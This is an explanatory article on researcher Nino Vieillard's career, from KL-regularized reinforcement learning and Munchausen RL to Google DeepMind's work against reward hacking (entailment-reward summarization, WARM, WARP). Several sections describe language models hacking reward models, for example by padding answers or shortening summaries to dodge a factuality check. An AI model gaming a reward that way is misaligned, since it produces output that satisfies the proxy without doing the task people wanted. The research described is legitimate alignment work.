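# Nino Vieillard: from regularized reinforcement learning to language-model post-training at Google DeepMind

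## Who is Nino Vieillard, and what is known of his career?

Nino Vieillard is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind who works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns what to do from rewards instead of worked examples. Between 2019 and 2022, while affiliated with both Google and a mathematics laboratory in Nancy, France, he published theory as well as algorithms for video games and simulated robots. Since 2023, most of his papers have been about language models, the systems behind chatbots, and especially the training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. He is one of many contributors to Gemma, Google's family of language models whose parameters anyone can download.

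Almost all the evidence about his career comes from the author lists of his papers and the addresses printed under them. The fullest list of his papers is *Nino Vieillard*, his page on dblp, a public computer science bibliography. In December 2025 it listed fifteen conference papers and twenty preprints, all co-authored and many of them two versions of the same work.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

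The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, such as a program that moves a figure through a maze. At each step, the program observes where the figure stands (the *state*), picks a move (the *action*) and receives a number called the *reward*, which in this example is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The rule can involve chance, such as going left at a particular junction nine times in ten.

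In a maze, the reward comes late, so an agent needs to estimate the value of its earlier moves. The *value function*, or q-function, estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a situation and then following a policy. *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2020) uses the standard definition, the expected sum of γᵗ·rₜ over all future steps t, counted from zero, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the exit gives a reward of 1, a left turn that leads to the exit on the third move is worth 0.9², or 0.81, and a right turn that needs five moves is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

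The agent does not have these figures at the start, so it guesses them, acts, and then corrects each guess using the reward it received plus its own guess about the next state. The general name for this is *approximate dynamic programming*, which means computing a good policy through repeated updates of a value function, each with some error. Vieillard worked for years on whether those errors accumulate or cancel out over thousands of updates.

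The *entropy* of a policy measures how spread out its choices are. It is −Σ p·ln p, where p is the probability of each action. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two actions. With a 90/10 split the entropy is 0.33, and a policy that always goes left has an entropy of zero. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a new policy p and an old policy p′, it is Σ p·ln(p/p′). Changing the policy from 50/50 to 90/10 gives a KL divergence of 0.37, and leaving it unchanged gives zero.

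Both keep an agent from relying too heavily on its current estimates. An agent that trusts them completely will turn left every time because 0.81 is higher than 0.66, even if the estimates are poor. *Regularization* adds a term to the training objective that limits how much a policy can change or how certain it can become. If the term is a KL penalty of weight τ, the best new policy is found by multiplying each old probability by exp(q/τ), then rescaling so that they sum to one. If the agent starts at fifty-fifty in the maze, its chance of going left rises to 82 percent under a weak penalty (τ = 0.1), but only to 54 percent under a strong one (τ = 1).

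### Google Brain and Nancy

The earliest paper dblp lists for Vieillard is *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration*, from June 2019, which he wrote with Olivier Pietquin and Matthieu Geist. Both men co-wrote every paper listed for him until June 2023. Bruno Scherrer, of Inria (France's national institute for digital science) in Nancy, joined them on the more mathematical papers, starting with *Momentum in Reinforcement Learning* in October 2019.

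Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin had a research programme before Vieillard began publishing. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) proposed a general theory of algorithms that use entropy or KL divergence to regularize learning, and a way to analyse how errors spread through them. The following year, Vieillard was first author of a paper on much the same problem. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues, 2020) analysed how the KL penalty affects errors. Tadashi Kozuno, then in Okinawa, and Rémi Munos of DeepMind also worked on it. The Munchausen paper, which proposed adding the logarithm of the agent's own policy to its reward, followed in July 2020. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted both of the 2020 papers.

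Both papers list him at the Brain Team of Google Research, where Pietquin and Geist also worked, and at the mathematics institute IECL in Nancy, with the Université de Lorraine and the national research bodies CNRS and Inria. He kept both affiliations through 2021. That year, *Implicitly Regularized RL with Implicit Q-values* (Vieillard, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) extended the work on regularization to tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a joint. It is his most recent first-author paper listed in dblp. He was still listed at Nancy in May 2022 on *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Kozuno, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which proved that a simple algorithm with both KL and entropy regularization needs close to the smallest possible number of samples from a simulator when the target error is small enough.

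One would expect a double address like this from a doctoral student shared by a company and a public laboratory. Two of Vieillard's later colleagues had such an arrangement in Lille. Hussenot was a student of Google Brain and Inria there under the CIFRE scheme, in which a French firm employs the student and a public laboratory supervises the research. Ferret took a doctorate at the same two places, with Pietquin and Philippe Preux as advisers. Web searches for Vieillard turned up no personal page, and no entry in theses.fr (the French thesis catalogue) or HAL (the French open archive), that would confirm his thesis title, defence date, supervisors and jury. Pietquin, Geist and Scherrer are the obvious candidates for supervisor based on the author lists, but this is a guess.

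Because Vieillard has no personal page, he has also left no account of his career comparable to those of his colleagues. His papers are joint work, so any opinion in a paper is shared by everyone who signed it.

### The move to language models

After May 2022, dblp lists no new preprint by him for a year. The next one, in May 2023, continues the theoretical work on regularization. Two papers on language models followed in June 2023. One is about making summaries factually consistent with their source, and the other is about distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's output probabilities. By January 2024 his listed affiliation was Google DeepMind. Google had merged its Brain team with DeepMind in April 2023, so he may not have changed employers. It is unclear when he left Nancy.

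The earlier terms apply to this work with little change. The language model is the agent, an action is the choice of the next piece of text, and the policy is the probabilities the model gives to the possible next pieces. Here, though, the model has already learned a great deal before it receives any reward. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) describe the standard procedure as three stages.

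In *pre-training*, the first stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text from the web, for example that "Paris" is likely after "The capital of France is". A model at this stage may answer a question with another question, since questions on the web often come in lists. All later training is called *post-training*, and it aims to make the model follow instructions and behave as wanted. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. An example might pair a request to summarize a letter in one sentence with a good summary.

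Reinforcement learning is the last stage, and answers are harder to score here than in the maze, where a program can check whether a figure has reached the exit. Nobody has a formula for a good summary. The usual substitute is a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score that stands in for human preference. People compare two summaries of the same letter and mark the better one, and training pushes the score of the preferred summary above that of the other. Ramé and colleagues use the common Bradley–Terry assumption, under which the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer the first answer. If the first answer leads by one point, that probability is about 73 percent.

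*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, then trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. The language model writes summaries of the letter, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The summaries improve at first, but later they may not, because the reward model only imitates human judgment, and a policy trained to score well tends to find its errors. *Reward hacking* means exploiting those errors to earn high scores without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, if the people who compared summaries were tired and leaned towards the longer one, the reward model gives longer summaries higher scores, and the language model learns to pad. Ramé and colleagues mention wordy and linguistically flawed output as known results of reward hacking, and they regard it as a safety risk once such models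 take part in important decisions.

The standard precaution is again the KL penalty. During RLHF, the trainers penalize the model for moving away from its SFT version, much as the penalty in the maze kept the new policy near the old one. In most of Vieillard's early work, though, the anchor was the policy of the previous step, which itself keeps changing. Even so, his expertise in KL regularization was relevant to language models from the start. No document says whether this is why he moved to them, and many of the people around him changed subject in the same period.

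### The group around Gemma

Several of those people had been his co-authors before any of them published with him on language models. In March 2021, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning* (Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2021) addressed the problem of learning from a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying out new actions. Vieillard and Léonard Hussenot were among its six authors. Three months later, *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) took a different approach to the same problem. Vieillard, Robert Dadashi and Hussenot worked on this paper too, joined by Olivier Bachem, also of the Brain team. These four are among the seven authors listed on the 2024 reward-model paper.

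Johan Ferret joined this group of coauthors on the June 2023 summarization paper. It has nineteen authors, and he shares first authorship with Paul Roit and Lior Shani. Alexandre Ramé joined in January 2024 as first and corresponding author of the reward-model paper, with Vieillard second. The names often appear together after that, and dblp lists all six on two more alignment papers in 2024. Vieillard also appears on the technical reports for Gemma 2 that year and MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, in 2025.

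Their roles are clearer than Vieillard's, because most of them have described their own. Dadashi is a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind in Paris, according to *Robert Dadashi's Homepage*. He built the RLHF layer of the first version of Bard, Google's chatbot and the forerunner of the Gemini app, around the turn of 2023, and has led the post-training of the Gemma models since late 2023. Hussenot, who works in Zürich and often in Paris, also says he leads the Gemma post-training team. The two men may share the job, or their accounts may date from different times, since Dadashi's list of models stops at Gemma 3n. Ferret is a research scientist who works on reinforcement learning and language models and has contributed to Bard, Gemini and Gemma. The evidence for Bachem and Ramé again comes from author lists. Bachem is often listed last, a place that by custom goes to the senior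 author, and Ramé is first author of the papers on averaging models.

The most recent document on Vieillard's position is Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026). It lists him as a "core contributor", one of about 75 in alphabetical order, along with Bachem, Dadashi, Ferret, Hussenot and Ramé. Pietquin and Geist are not among the contributors. The report doesn't give job titles or places of work, so his rank at Google DeepMind and the city he works in are unknown. Paris is a reasonable guess because Dadashi works there, but Nancy is the only city that any of these documents connects with Vieillard.

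## What did his doctoral work show about regularization?

Between 2019 and 2022, Vieillard and his co-authors worked out why it helps an agent to keep each new policy near the last one. They explained that a KL penalty makes the agent average its past value estimates, so errors made at different times can cancel out. They then got this effect in a neural network by adding a single term to the reward.

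### The problem of errors

Value iteration, a basic form of dynamic programming, computes each update as if the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value. A policy that always takes that action is called *greedy*. The updates contain errors because the agent sees only a sample of what can happen and a neural network fits that sample imperfectly. Each update builds on the last, so earlier errors carry over.

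A greedy policy handles these errors badly. In the maze example, going left was worth 0.81 and going right 0.66, a gap of 0.15. Suppose the errors alternately add 0.2 to that gap and subtract 0.2. The estimated gap is 0.35 after one update and −0.05 after the next, so the agent switches between left and right forever, even though the errors average to zero.

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2019), in *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration*, tried to slow the switching down. They revived a 2002 algorithm by Sham Kakade and John Langford, in which the agent mixes a share of the new greedy policy into its old one, and added it to DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the value function with a neural network. On Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole for up to 500 steps, their agent settled at an average of about 480 steps and DQN at about 300. They acknowledge that poor settings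 for DQN may explain part of the difference. The agent also beat DQN on 15 of 20 Atari video games, though learning was less steady there than on Cartpole. A very small share of the greedy policy gave the steadiest but slowest learning, so they let the share adapt during training.

The other approach, which Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues took in *Momentum in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), was to keep a running average of the value functions and make the agent greedy with respect to that average. In the maze, the averaged gap approaches 0.15 and the agent settles on going left. Their version of DQN beat the original on 16 of 20 Atari games, with an average improvement of 45 percent. The theory was less satisfactory, because their convergence result assumes that errors still average zero after passing through the agent's later policies, even though those policies depend on the errors.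 They admitted that this assumption may seem very strong, and supported it with simulations on small random problems.

### What a KL penalty does

In the same month, Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist's *On Connections between Constrained Optimization and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) matched several learning algorithms with known optimization methods. These included mirror descent, in which each step stays near the previous point, and dual averaging, which bases each step on all past gradients. The following year, Vieillard and colleagues proved in *Leverage the Average* that an agent with a KL penalty does both at once.

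Under a KL penalty, as in the maze, each new policy is the old one multiplied by exp(q/τ) and rescaled. If the first policy gave every action equal probability, the policy after k updates is therefore proportional to exp((q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ)/τ), where q₁ to qₖ are all the value functions used so far. The policy depends on the sum of every past estimate, which is k times their average. In the maze, the errors of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel in that sum. After twenty updates the estimated gaps add up to 3, and with τ = 1 the agent goes left 95 percent of the time.

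The main theorem limits how much worse the agent's policy can be than the best possible one. Write εⱼ for the error in update j, and |εⱼ| for its size at the state and action where it is largest. Apart from a term that fades as the updates go on, the loss is at most:

- without regularization, 2γ/(1−γ)² times a weighted average of the sizes |ε₁|, …, |εₖ|
- with a KL penalty, 2/(1−γ) times the size of the average error, |(ε₁ + … + εₖ)/k|

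1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For γ = 0.99 it is 100, and its square is 10,000. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, so values lie between −100 and 100, and every update has an error of size 0.01 with alternating sign. The unregularized bound is then 198, which is almost uninformative because no policy can lose more than 200. With the KL penalty, the average error is zero after every even number of updates, so this part of the loss vanishes. If all the errors had the same sign, they would not cancel, but the bound with the penalty would still be only 2.

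But the penalty slows learning. The term that fades, which reflects the agent's starting point, shrinks in proportion to 1/k with the penalty and to γᵏ without it. In this example, after 1,000 updates, the term is still at least 40 with the penalty but below 1 without it. A stronger penalty makes the term larger.

Geist and colleagues had already shown that regularization does no harm, but their bounds were no better than those for unregularized algorithms. Other researchers had proved that certain algorithms average their errors, but their bounds included the factor 1/(1−γ)². *Leverage the Average* was the first to combine this averaging with a smaller factor.

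The results for entropy regularization were less favourable. Alone, it gives no better bound than no regularization. Added to a KL penalty, it brings back the factor 1/(1−γ)² and replaces the plain average of the errors with a moving average that gives recent errors more weight. It also changes the problem, because the agent now aims for a partly random policy.

A larger limitation is that the proof assumes the agent computes each new policy exactly. This is easy if the policy is kept in a table, but a neural network agent would have to store every network it had ever used, since each policy depends on all the earlier value functions. Researchers usually train a second network to approximate the policy instead, which adds errors that the proof does not cover. Vieillard and colleagues tested several such approximations on Cartpole and the Atari game Asterix. All of them beat DQN over a wide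 range of settings, and a KL penalty alone did about as well as a KL penalty with entropy.

### Munchausen reinforcement learning

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist found a way around the problem a few months later. They named it after Baron Munchausen, who in an eighteenth-century tale pulls himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If an agent knew the best policy, the logarithm of that policy would be a perfect guide, since it is zero for the best action and minus infinity for every other. The agent doesn't know the best policy, so they use the logarithm of its current policy instead, replacing the reward r with r + ατ ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent gives to action a in state s, and α is a number between 0 and 1.

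The agent also has to choose its actions by a *softmax*, which means with probabilities proportional to exp(q/τ). This is the policy that maximizes the expected value plus τ times the entropy. Now take α = 1. Because of the added term, the value function contains τ ln π_old, where π_old is the policy from the previous update. Write it as q = q′ + τ ln π_old, with q′ standing for everything else. The quantity that the new policy π maximizes is then

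Σ π·q − τ Σ π·ln π = Σ π·q′ − τ Σ π·ln(π/π_old).

The last sum is the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. So the agent acts exactly as if it had a KL penalty of weight τ, although its objective contains no such term. It doesn't need to store its old policies, because the value function already encodes them. It only has to compute a softmax of the network's output, and when there are few actions, as in Atari games, it can do this exactly. The network still makes errors in estimating values, but the theorem covers these errors.

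In their experiments they set α to 0.9 and τ to 0.03, which is equivalent to a KL penalty of weight ατ = 0.027 plus an entropy term of weight (1−α)τ = 0.003. The agent they tested therefore has a weaker guarantee than the main theorem's, whose bound has the factor 1/(1−γ) and holds for α = 1. At α = 0.9, the factor is 1/(1−γ)² and the bound depends on a moving average of the errors, with a weight of 0.1 on the latest error, 0.09 on the one before, and so on.

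At these settings the added term is small, about −0.0003 for an action of probability 0.99, −0.019 for 0.5 and −0.124 for 0.01. It penalizes actions that the agent already considers poor. Because a logarithm has no lower limit, they cut τ ln π off at −1, so the penalty never exceeds 0.9.

Munchausen learning also widens the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the others, which makes it harder for an error to change the agent's choice. The printed theorem gives the factor of increase as (1+α)/(1−α), or 19 for α = 0.9. This appears to be a slip, because the last step of the proof multiplies the gap by 1 + α/(1−α), which equals 1/(1−α), or 10. Even a factor of 10 would widen a gap of 0.15 to 1.5, too large for an error of 0.2 to reverse.

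A wide gap probably doesn't explain the method's success, though. On Asterix, an older method called advantage learning produced a wider gap than Munchausen learning but scored about 13,000 points, compared with Munchausen learning's 20,000. A version of DQN that used a different optimizer, Adam, to adjust the network's parameters had the narrowest gap and scored about 15,000. Following work by Harm van Seijen and colleagues, the paper suggests that a uniform gap across situations may matter more than a wide one.

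### The Atari results

The main test covered 60 Atari games, with each agent trained on 200 million frames per game. The scores below are averages over three runs with different random seeds, scaled so that 0 percent matches random play and 100 percent matches a human player. M-DQN is DQN with the Munchausen term. C51 and IQN learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just its average, and M-IQN adds the Munchausen term to IQN. Rainbow combines C51 with several other improvements.

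| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Games above human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 71% | 23 |
| C51 | 339% | 111% | 33 |
| M-DQN | 340% | 124% | 37 |
| Rainbow | 414% | 150% | 43 |
| IQN | 441% | 139% | 41 |
| M-IQN | 563% | 165% | 43 |

M-DQN beat DQN on 53 of the 60 games, with a median improvement of 45 percent. M-IQN beat IQN on 40, but the median improvement was only about 9 percent, so a few games account for much of its lead in the mean.

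The Munchausen term helps somewhat less than the gap between 228 and 340 percent suggests, because M-DQN uses the Adam optimizer while the DQN in the table uses the original one, RMSProp. When Vieillard and colleagues changed only the optimizer, DQN became competitive with C51. Also adding entropy brought no further gain, but adding the Munchausen term did, and M-DQN had a higher mean and median score than every other variant.

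The four NeurIPS reviewers of Vieillard and colleagues' paper were impressed by M-DQN's scores, but one wanted the main figure to include the improved DQN, which would have made M-DQN's lead look smaller. In the published version, the researchers acknowledge that the improved DQN could be a better baseline, but they keep the original DQN in the main comparison to stay in line with the literature.

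Another reviewer objected to the claim that M-IQN set a new state of the art, because the paper's tests left out FQF, an algorithm that had already beaten both Rainbow and IQN in 2019. The final version still makes the claim and mentions FQF only as another algorithm to which the method could apply. The same reviewer complained that the method adds three settings (α, τ and the cut-off) and that the paper reports only one combination of them. In their rebuttal, the authors planned a sensitivity analysis and results with FQF, but the appendices of the November 2020 version list neither, so both objections still apply.

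They had a better answer to the complaint that their scores were not comparable with those in earlier papers. They had deliberately used a newer, harder version of the test, in which the game sometimes ignores the agent's latest command and repeats the previous one. On Asterix, Rainbow scored about 350,000 under the old rules and 18,000 under the new ones. Under the old rules, M-DQN still beat DQN, and M-IQN still beat Rainbow and IQN. However, they checked only this game and drew no general conclusion from it.

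The most sceptical reviewer thought the method was a known kind of algorithm under a new name, and could not see how a theorem from *Leverage the Average* could apply to neural networks when that paper had excluded them. After the rebuttal, the reviewer accepted that getting a KL penalty without writing one into the update seemed to be a new result. The derivation also resolves the second objection, because the policy step is exact here. But the theorem takes the errors as given, so it can't show that a neural network's errors on Atari games cancel. If those errors are biased in one direction, averaging will not remove them.

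### Continuous actions, sample sizes and recorded data

Munchausen agents need a short list of actions, because a softmax involves a sum over all of them. A robot's joint can turn by any amount, so no such list exists. In *Implicitly Regularized RL with Implicit Q-values*, Vieillard and colleagues derived q from the policy instead of the policy from q. Their agent learns a policy π and a value v for each state, and q is defined as τ ln π(a|s) + v(s). Since v is the same for every action in a state, the policy is automatically the softmax of q, without computing the sum. The result is again value iteration with both KL and entropy regularization. On classic control tasks, the method was competitive with the best existing ones.

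All of these bounds depend on the size of the errors, but they don't cover how much data is needed to keep the errors small. Kozuno and twelve coauthors, with Vieillard listed third, answered this for problems small enough to fit in a table, where the agent can query a simulator. With H = 1/(1−γ), X states and A actions, the number of samples needed is H³XA divided by the square of the target error, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that in general. Ordinary Q-learning needs H⁴ instead of H³, which at γ = 0.99 means a hundred times as many samples.

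They also showed that while the KL penalty averages out sampling errors, entropy speeds up convergence, so the agent needs fewer updates and can use more samples for each. The result holds only when the target error for the final policy is small (0.01 or less at γ = 0.99), and they do not know whether this is a limit of the algorithm or of their proof.

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recorded experience. It cannot correct an overrated action by trying it, so it may come to prefer actions that are missing from the recordings. Agents often get a bonus for unfamiliar actions to encourage exploration, but Rezaeifar and colleagues, again with Vieillard as third author, subtracted the bonus instead. They subtracted it from the estimated value of the next action, because the recorded actions are all familiar and subtracting it from their rewards would have almost no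 effect. This method is a limiting case of a KL penalty towards a fixed policy built from the data, which is closer to the penalty in RLHF than his earlier work was. They measured familiarity by how well a neural network could reconstruct an action after compressing it, and their agent was competitive with the best methods on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. Another measure, random network distillation, did poorly in their tests, but other researchers returned to it in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023). *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) applied anti-exploration to agents that also learn a model of their environment.

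## How did he and his co-authors try to limit reward hacking?

Vieillard and his co-authors tried to limit reward hacking by working on both the reward and the policy trained on it. In 2023 they trained a summarizer with a reward for summaries supported by the source text. In January 2024 they averaged the parameters of several reward models to get a more reliable one (WARM), which delayed reward hacking in their tests but did not eliminate it. In June they averaged policies (WARP).

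### A reward for factual consistency

Language models that summarize news often add claims that the article doesn't contain, partly because they learn from example summaries that do the same. XSum, a training collection of 200,000 BBC articles, uses each article's opening sentence as a summary of the rest, but only about 20 percent of these sentences follow from the text below them.

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained such a model further with reinforcement learning. Their reward came from an existing *entailment model*, a classifier that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so a summary rated 0.9 receives −0.11 and one rated 0.1 receives −2.3. Computing the reward requires no reference summaries or new human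 preference labels.

An easy way to hack this reward is to write very little, because a summary without details has no false ones. To prevent this, the researchers added a KL penalty towards the supervised model. They gave the penalty a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and the entailment reward the remaining 0.9 or 0.8. The model with the weaker penalty also sampled its words more freely. These are the results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters:

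| | Supervised | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the classifier accepts | 64% | 83% | 95% |
| Human ratings: supported by the article | 27% | 39% | 57% |
| Human ratings: covers the important points | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Human ratings: concise | 35% | 45% | 61% |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-1) | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length (words and punctuation marks) | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

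The human ratings, from three raters on each of 100 articles, are better evidence than the classifier scores in the first row, because the same classifier supplied the reward. The gap between 95 and 57 percent shows how much the classifier missed. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected, and in 28 of them the fault was a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on its own background knowledge, so training with it as the reward could not remove them.

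The summaries also lost detail. The researchers looked at 60 cases in which the classifier changed its verdict during training, usually from rejection to acceptance, and in 27 of them the summary had dropped some detail. For example, "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became "arrested". Human raters still thought the shorter summaries covered the important points better. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, hacked the reward outright by writing summaries half as long as the references. The length of the two larger models' summaries hardly changed. Larger models may therefore be less prone to this kind of hacking, but the evidence comes from only three models in one family.

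### Averaging reward models

An entailment classifier measures a single quality, so a general assistant needs a reward model trained on preferences. Errors in such a model are harder to identify. In WARM, Ramé and colleagues trace reward hacking to two causes.

One cause of reward hacking is drift. The reward model learns from comparisons collected before reinforcement learning begins. As the policy changes, its answers look less like the ones in those comparisons, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. The other cause is inconsistent labels, since people often judge by simple cues such as length, politeness or bullet points. In the data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, labellers agreed on only 72.6 percent of comparisons.

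An older remedy is prediction ensembling, which runs several reward models and averages their scores. With M models, it needs M times the memory and computation. WARM instead combines the models before anyone uses them:

1. Every reward model starts from the same pre-trained language model, after supervised fine-tuning, with the same scoring layer on top.
2. M separate training runs use the same comparisons, but in different orders and with slightly different settings, such as the learning rate. In a variant named Baklava, the runs start from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning.
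3. The parameters of the M models are averaged into a single model, φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M.

The result costs no more to run than one ordinary reward model.

It is surprising that averaging parameters works, because neural networks are not linear and the midpoint between two good sets of parameters could be useless. Two networks trained from scratch may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, in which case averaging mixes unrelated units. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model usually avoid this problem, a property called *linear mode connectivity*. If two reward models with this property are 75 and 76 percent accurate, the model halfway between them is at least 75.5 percent accurate. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models have this property because they tend to stay in the same "basin", a region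 of parameter space where the error is low throughout.

A shared start is not enough by itself. Ramé and colleagues note that the property fails for networks trained from scratch, even from identical random parameters. *LEMUR* (2026) gives an example of averaging failing outside language models, using two policies for a simulated running robot. The policies were trained from the same initial parameters towards different goals, and no mixture of them was an adequate compromise.

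### Why averaging parameters differs from averaging scores

To a first approximation, both methods give the same scores. Ramé and colleagues explain the remaining difference with a simplified two-layer network. The first layer picks out features of an answer, and the second scores them. Each training run learns a given feature with probability p. The variable f is 1 if the run learned the feature and 0 otherwise. Both layers contain f, so the feature's influence on the score is f × f.

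An ensemble averages the product f × f over many runs, which gives p because f × f equals f. WARM averages each layer first, so each layer's average is p and the product of the two averages is p².

Suppose 90 percent of runs learn to check whether a summary covers the main point of a post, and 20 percent learn a quirk that helps them fit some mislabelled comparisons. In an ensemble, the two features have weights of 0.9 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. In WARM, they have weights of 0.81 and 0.04, a ratio of about 20 to 1, because averaging the parameters suppresses what only a few runs have learned.

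The derivation assumes that features do not overlap, that the input is a list of these features with little noise, and that a run learns each feature completely or not at all. It also assumes unlimited training data and an unlimited number of runs. Real reward models meet none of these assumptions exactly, so p² indicates a tendency and doesn't predict actual weights. With L layers instead of two, the same reasoning gives p to the power L.

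WARM cannot fix a bias that every run learns. If all the runs learn to favour long summaries, for example, p is 1, and squaring it changes nothing. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably reproduce such a bias. The KL penalty in Vieillard's doctoral work had a similar limit, because it cancelled errors only where they differed.

To test the idea, the researchers swapped 25 percent of the training labels. The averaged model fitted far fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble of the same two models did. It was slightly less accurate on the correct training labels, but more accurate on summaries from new sources. That pattern fits the theory, though the advantage on new summaries was at most about two percentage points.

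### The summarization tests

All the main experiments used one task, summarizing Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, replaced human labellers in choosing the better summary in each training pair. The reward models were much smaller than PaLM-L. To detect hacking, Ramé and colleagues used a larger "control" reward model that was not used to train the policy, and had PaLM-L compare the finished summaries.

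They first tested WARM with *best-of-N sampling*, which generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Summaries chosen by WARM beat randomly chosen ones from the same language model in up to 92.5 percent of comparisons. No other selection method won more than half of its comparisons against an average of six reward models.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward model, because training changes the policy to raise its reward. After 3,500 steps with an average of six reward models, the policy won 99.8 percent of comparisons with the supervised model it had started from. It won 79.4 percent of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. Both results come from runs without swapped labels.

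The control scores rose and then collapsed, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Averaging more models delayed the collapse. Averaging ten delayed it further than averaging six but did not raise the peak score, possibly because the four extra models were individually less accurate.

The margins are large, but PaLM-L both labelled the training data and judged the final results. A reward model that learned PaLM-L's preferences would do well here even where people disagreed with them. Ramé and colleagues used AI labels because human judgments cost more, and they cite evidence that such labels agree with human ones about as well as human labellers agree with each other. The control model is a useful second check, but it is not a human judge either.

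The comparison with ensembles is also incomplete. Because of the cost, the researchers tested ensembles of only two models. WARM had higher control scores even when it too used two, but the tests do not show how an ensemble of six would have done. The six models that WARM averaged were the best of ten, ranked on a separate set of 92,000 labelled comparisons that included summaries from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. A developer without such a set could not choose models in the same way.

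Unlike WARM, ensembles can combine models of different designs, and disagreement among their members can warn that a score is unreliable. WARM also does not claim to solve the safety problem. Its limitations section says the method "must be considered within the larger context of responsible AI", since it improves only the reward model and leaves the other difficulties of RLHF untouched.

Ramé, the first author, had published on weight averaging since 2022. He was also first author of *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averaged policies trained for different rewards.

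### Averaging policies

Five months later, *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), on which Vieillard was third of ten authors, applied weight averaging to the policy. The goal was a better trade-off between a high reward and a small KL divergence from the supervised model. In runs with Gemma 7B, a KL penalty of weight 0.1 stopped the reward from rising past about −0.62. Without any penalty, the reward rose fast, but mostly through hacking.

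WARP first replaces the penalty's usual fixed anchor, the supervised model, with a moving average of the policy's own parameters. After every training step, the new average is 99 percent the old average and 1 percent the current policy. The supervised model's share falls to 37 percent after 100 steps and to almost nothing by the end of a 9,000-step run. The penalty therefore still limits how fast the policy changes, but it no longer limits how far the policy can move from the supervised model.

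This brings the method closer to Vieillard's doctoral work, where the anchor also moved with the policy. Ramé and colleagues cite work including the 2019 theory by Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin for the claim that a moving average approximates mirror descent.

The second stage merges policies trained separately, usually two, which see the prompts in different orders. The changes that these runs make to the starting parameters are almost at right angles to each other. An ordinary average of two equally large changes at right angles is only 71 percent as large as either, so the merged model ends up closer to the start. WARP instead uses *spherical interpolation*, which follows the arc between the two changes and keeps their full size. The merged policy earned a higher reward than either original, but its KL divergence was slightly higher.

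The last stage blends the merged policy with the starting model, usually at 30 percent merged policy and 70 percent starting model. This loses some reward, but the KL divergence falls by a larger proportion, so the trade-off between the two is better than stopping an ordinary training run early would give. The procedure can then start again from the new model.

In side-by-side comparisons, a score of 0.5 meant "slightly better" and 1 meant "better". Against Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, the existing Gemma 7B release scored 0.08. A policy trained with only the moving anchor scored 0.07, one round of WARP scored 0.13, and three rounds scored 0.18. Two more rounds brought no further gain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three rounds of WARP scored 66.8 percent, compared with 55.6 percent for the Gemma release.

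The extra computation may explain part of this gain. Training two policies in each of three rounds took 46,000 steps in total, about five times as many as a standard single run. Ramé and colleagues present this as an advantage because it gives developers a way to improve alignment by using more computing power.

WARP offers weaker evidence about reward hacking than WARM does. The researchers used the largest reward model they had, so they could not check its scores against a stronger one. They acknowledged that the reward model is accurate only while the policy stays near the supervised model, so they added the side-by-side comparisons and benchmarks. WARP also loosens the standard protection against hacking, which makes it more dependent on a good reward model. They also wrote that repeated rounds of WARP would call for repeated safety assessments.

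### Later tests and rival remedies

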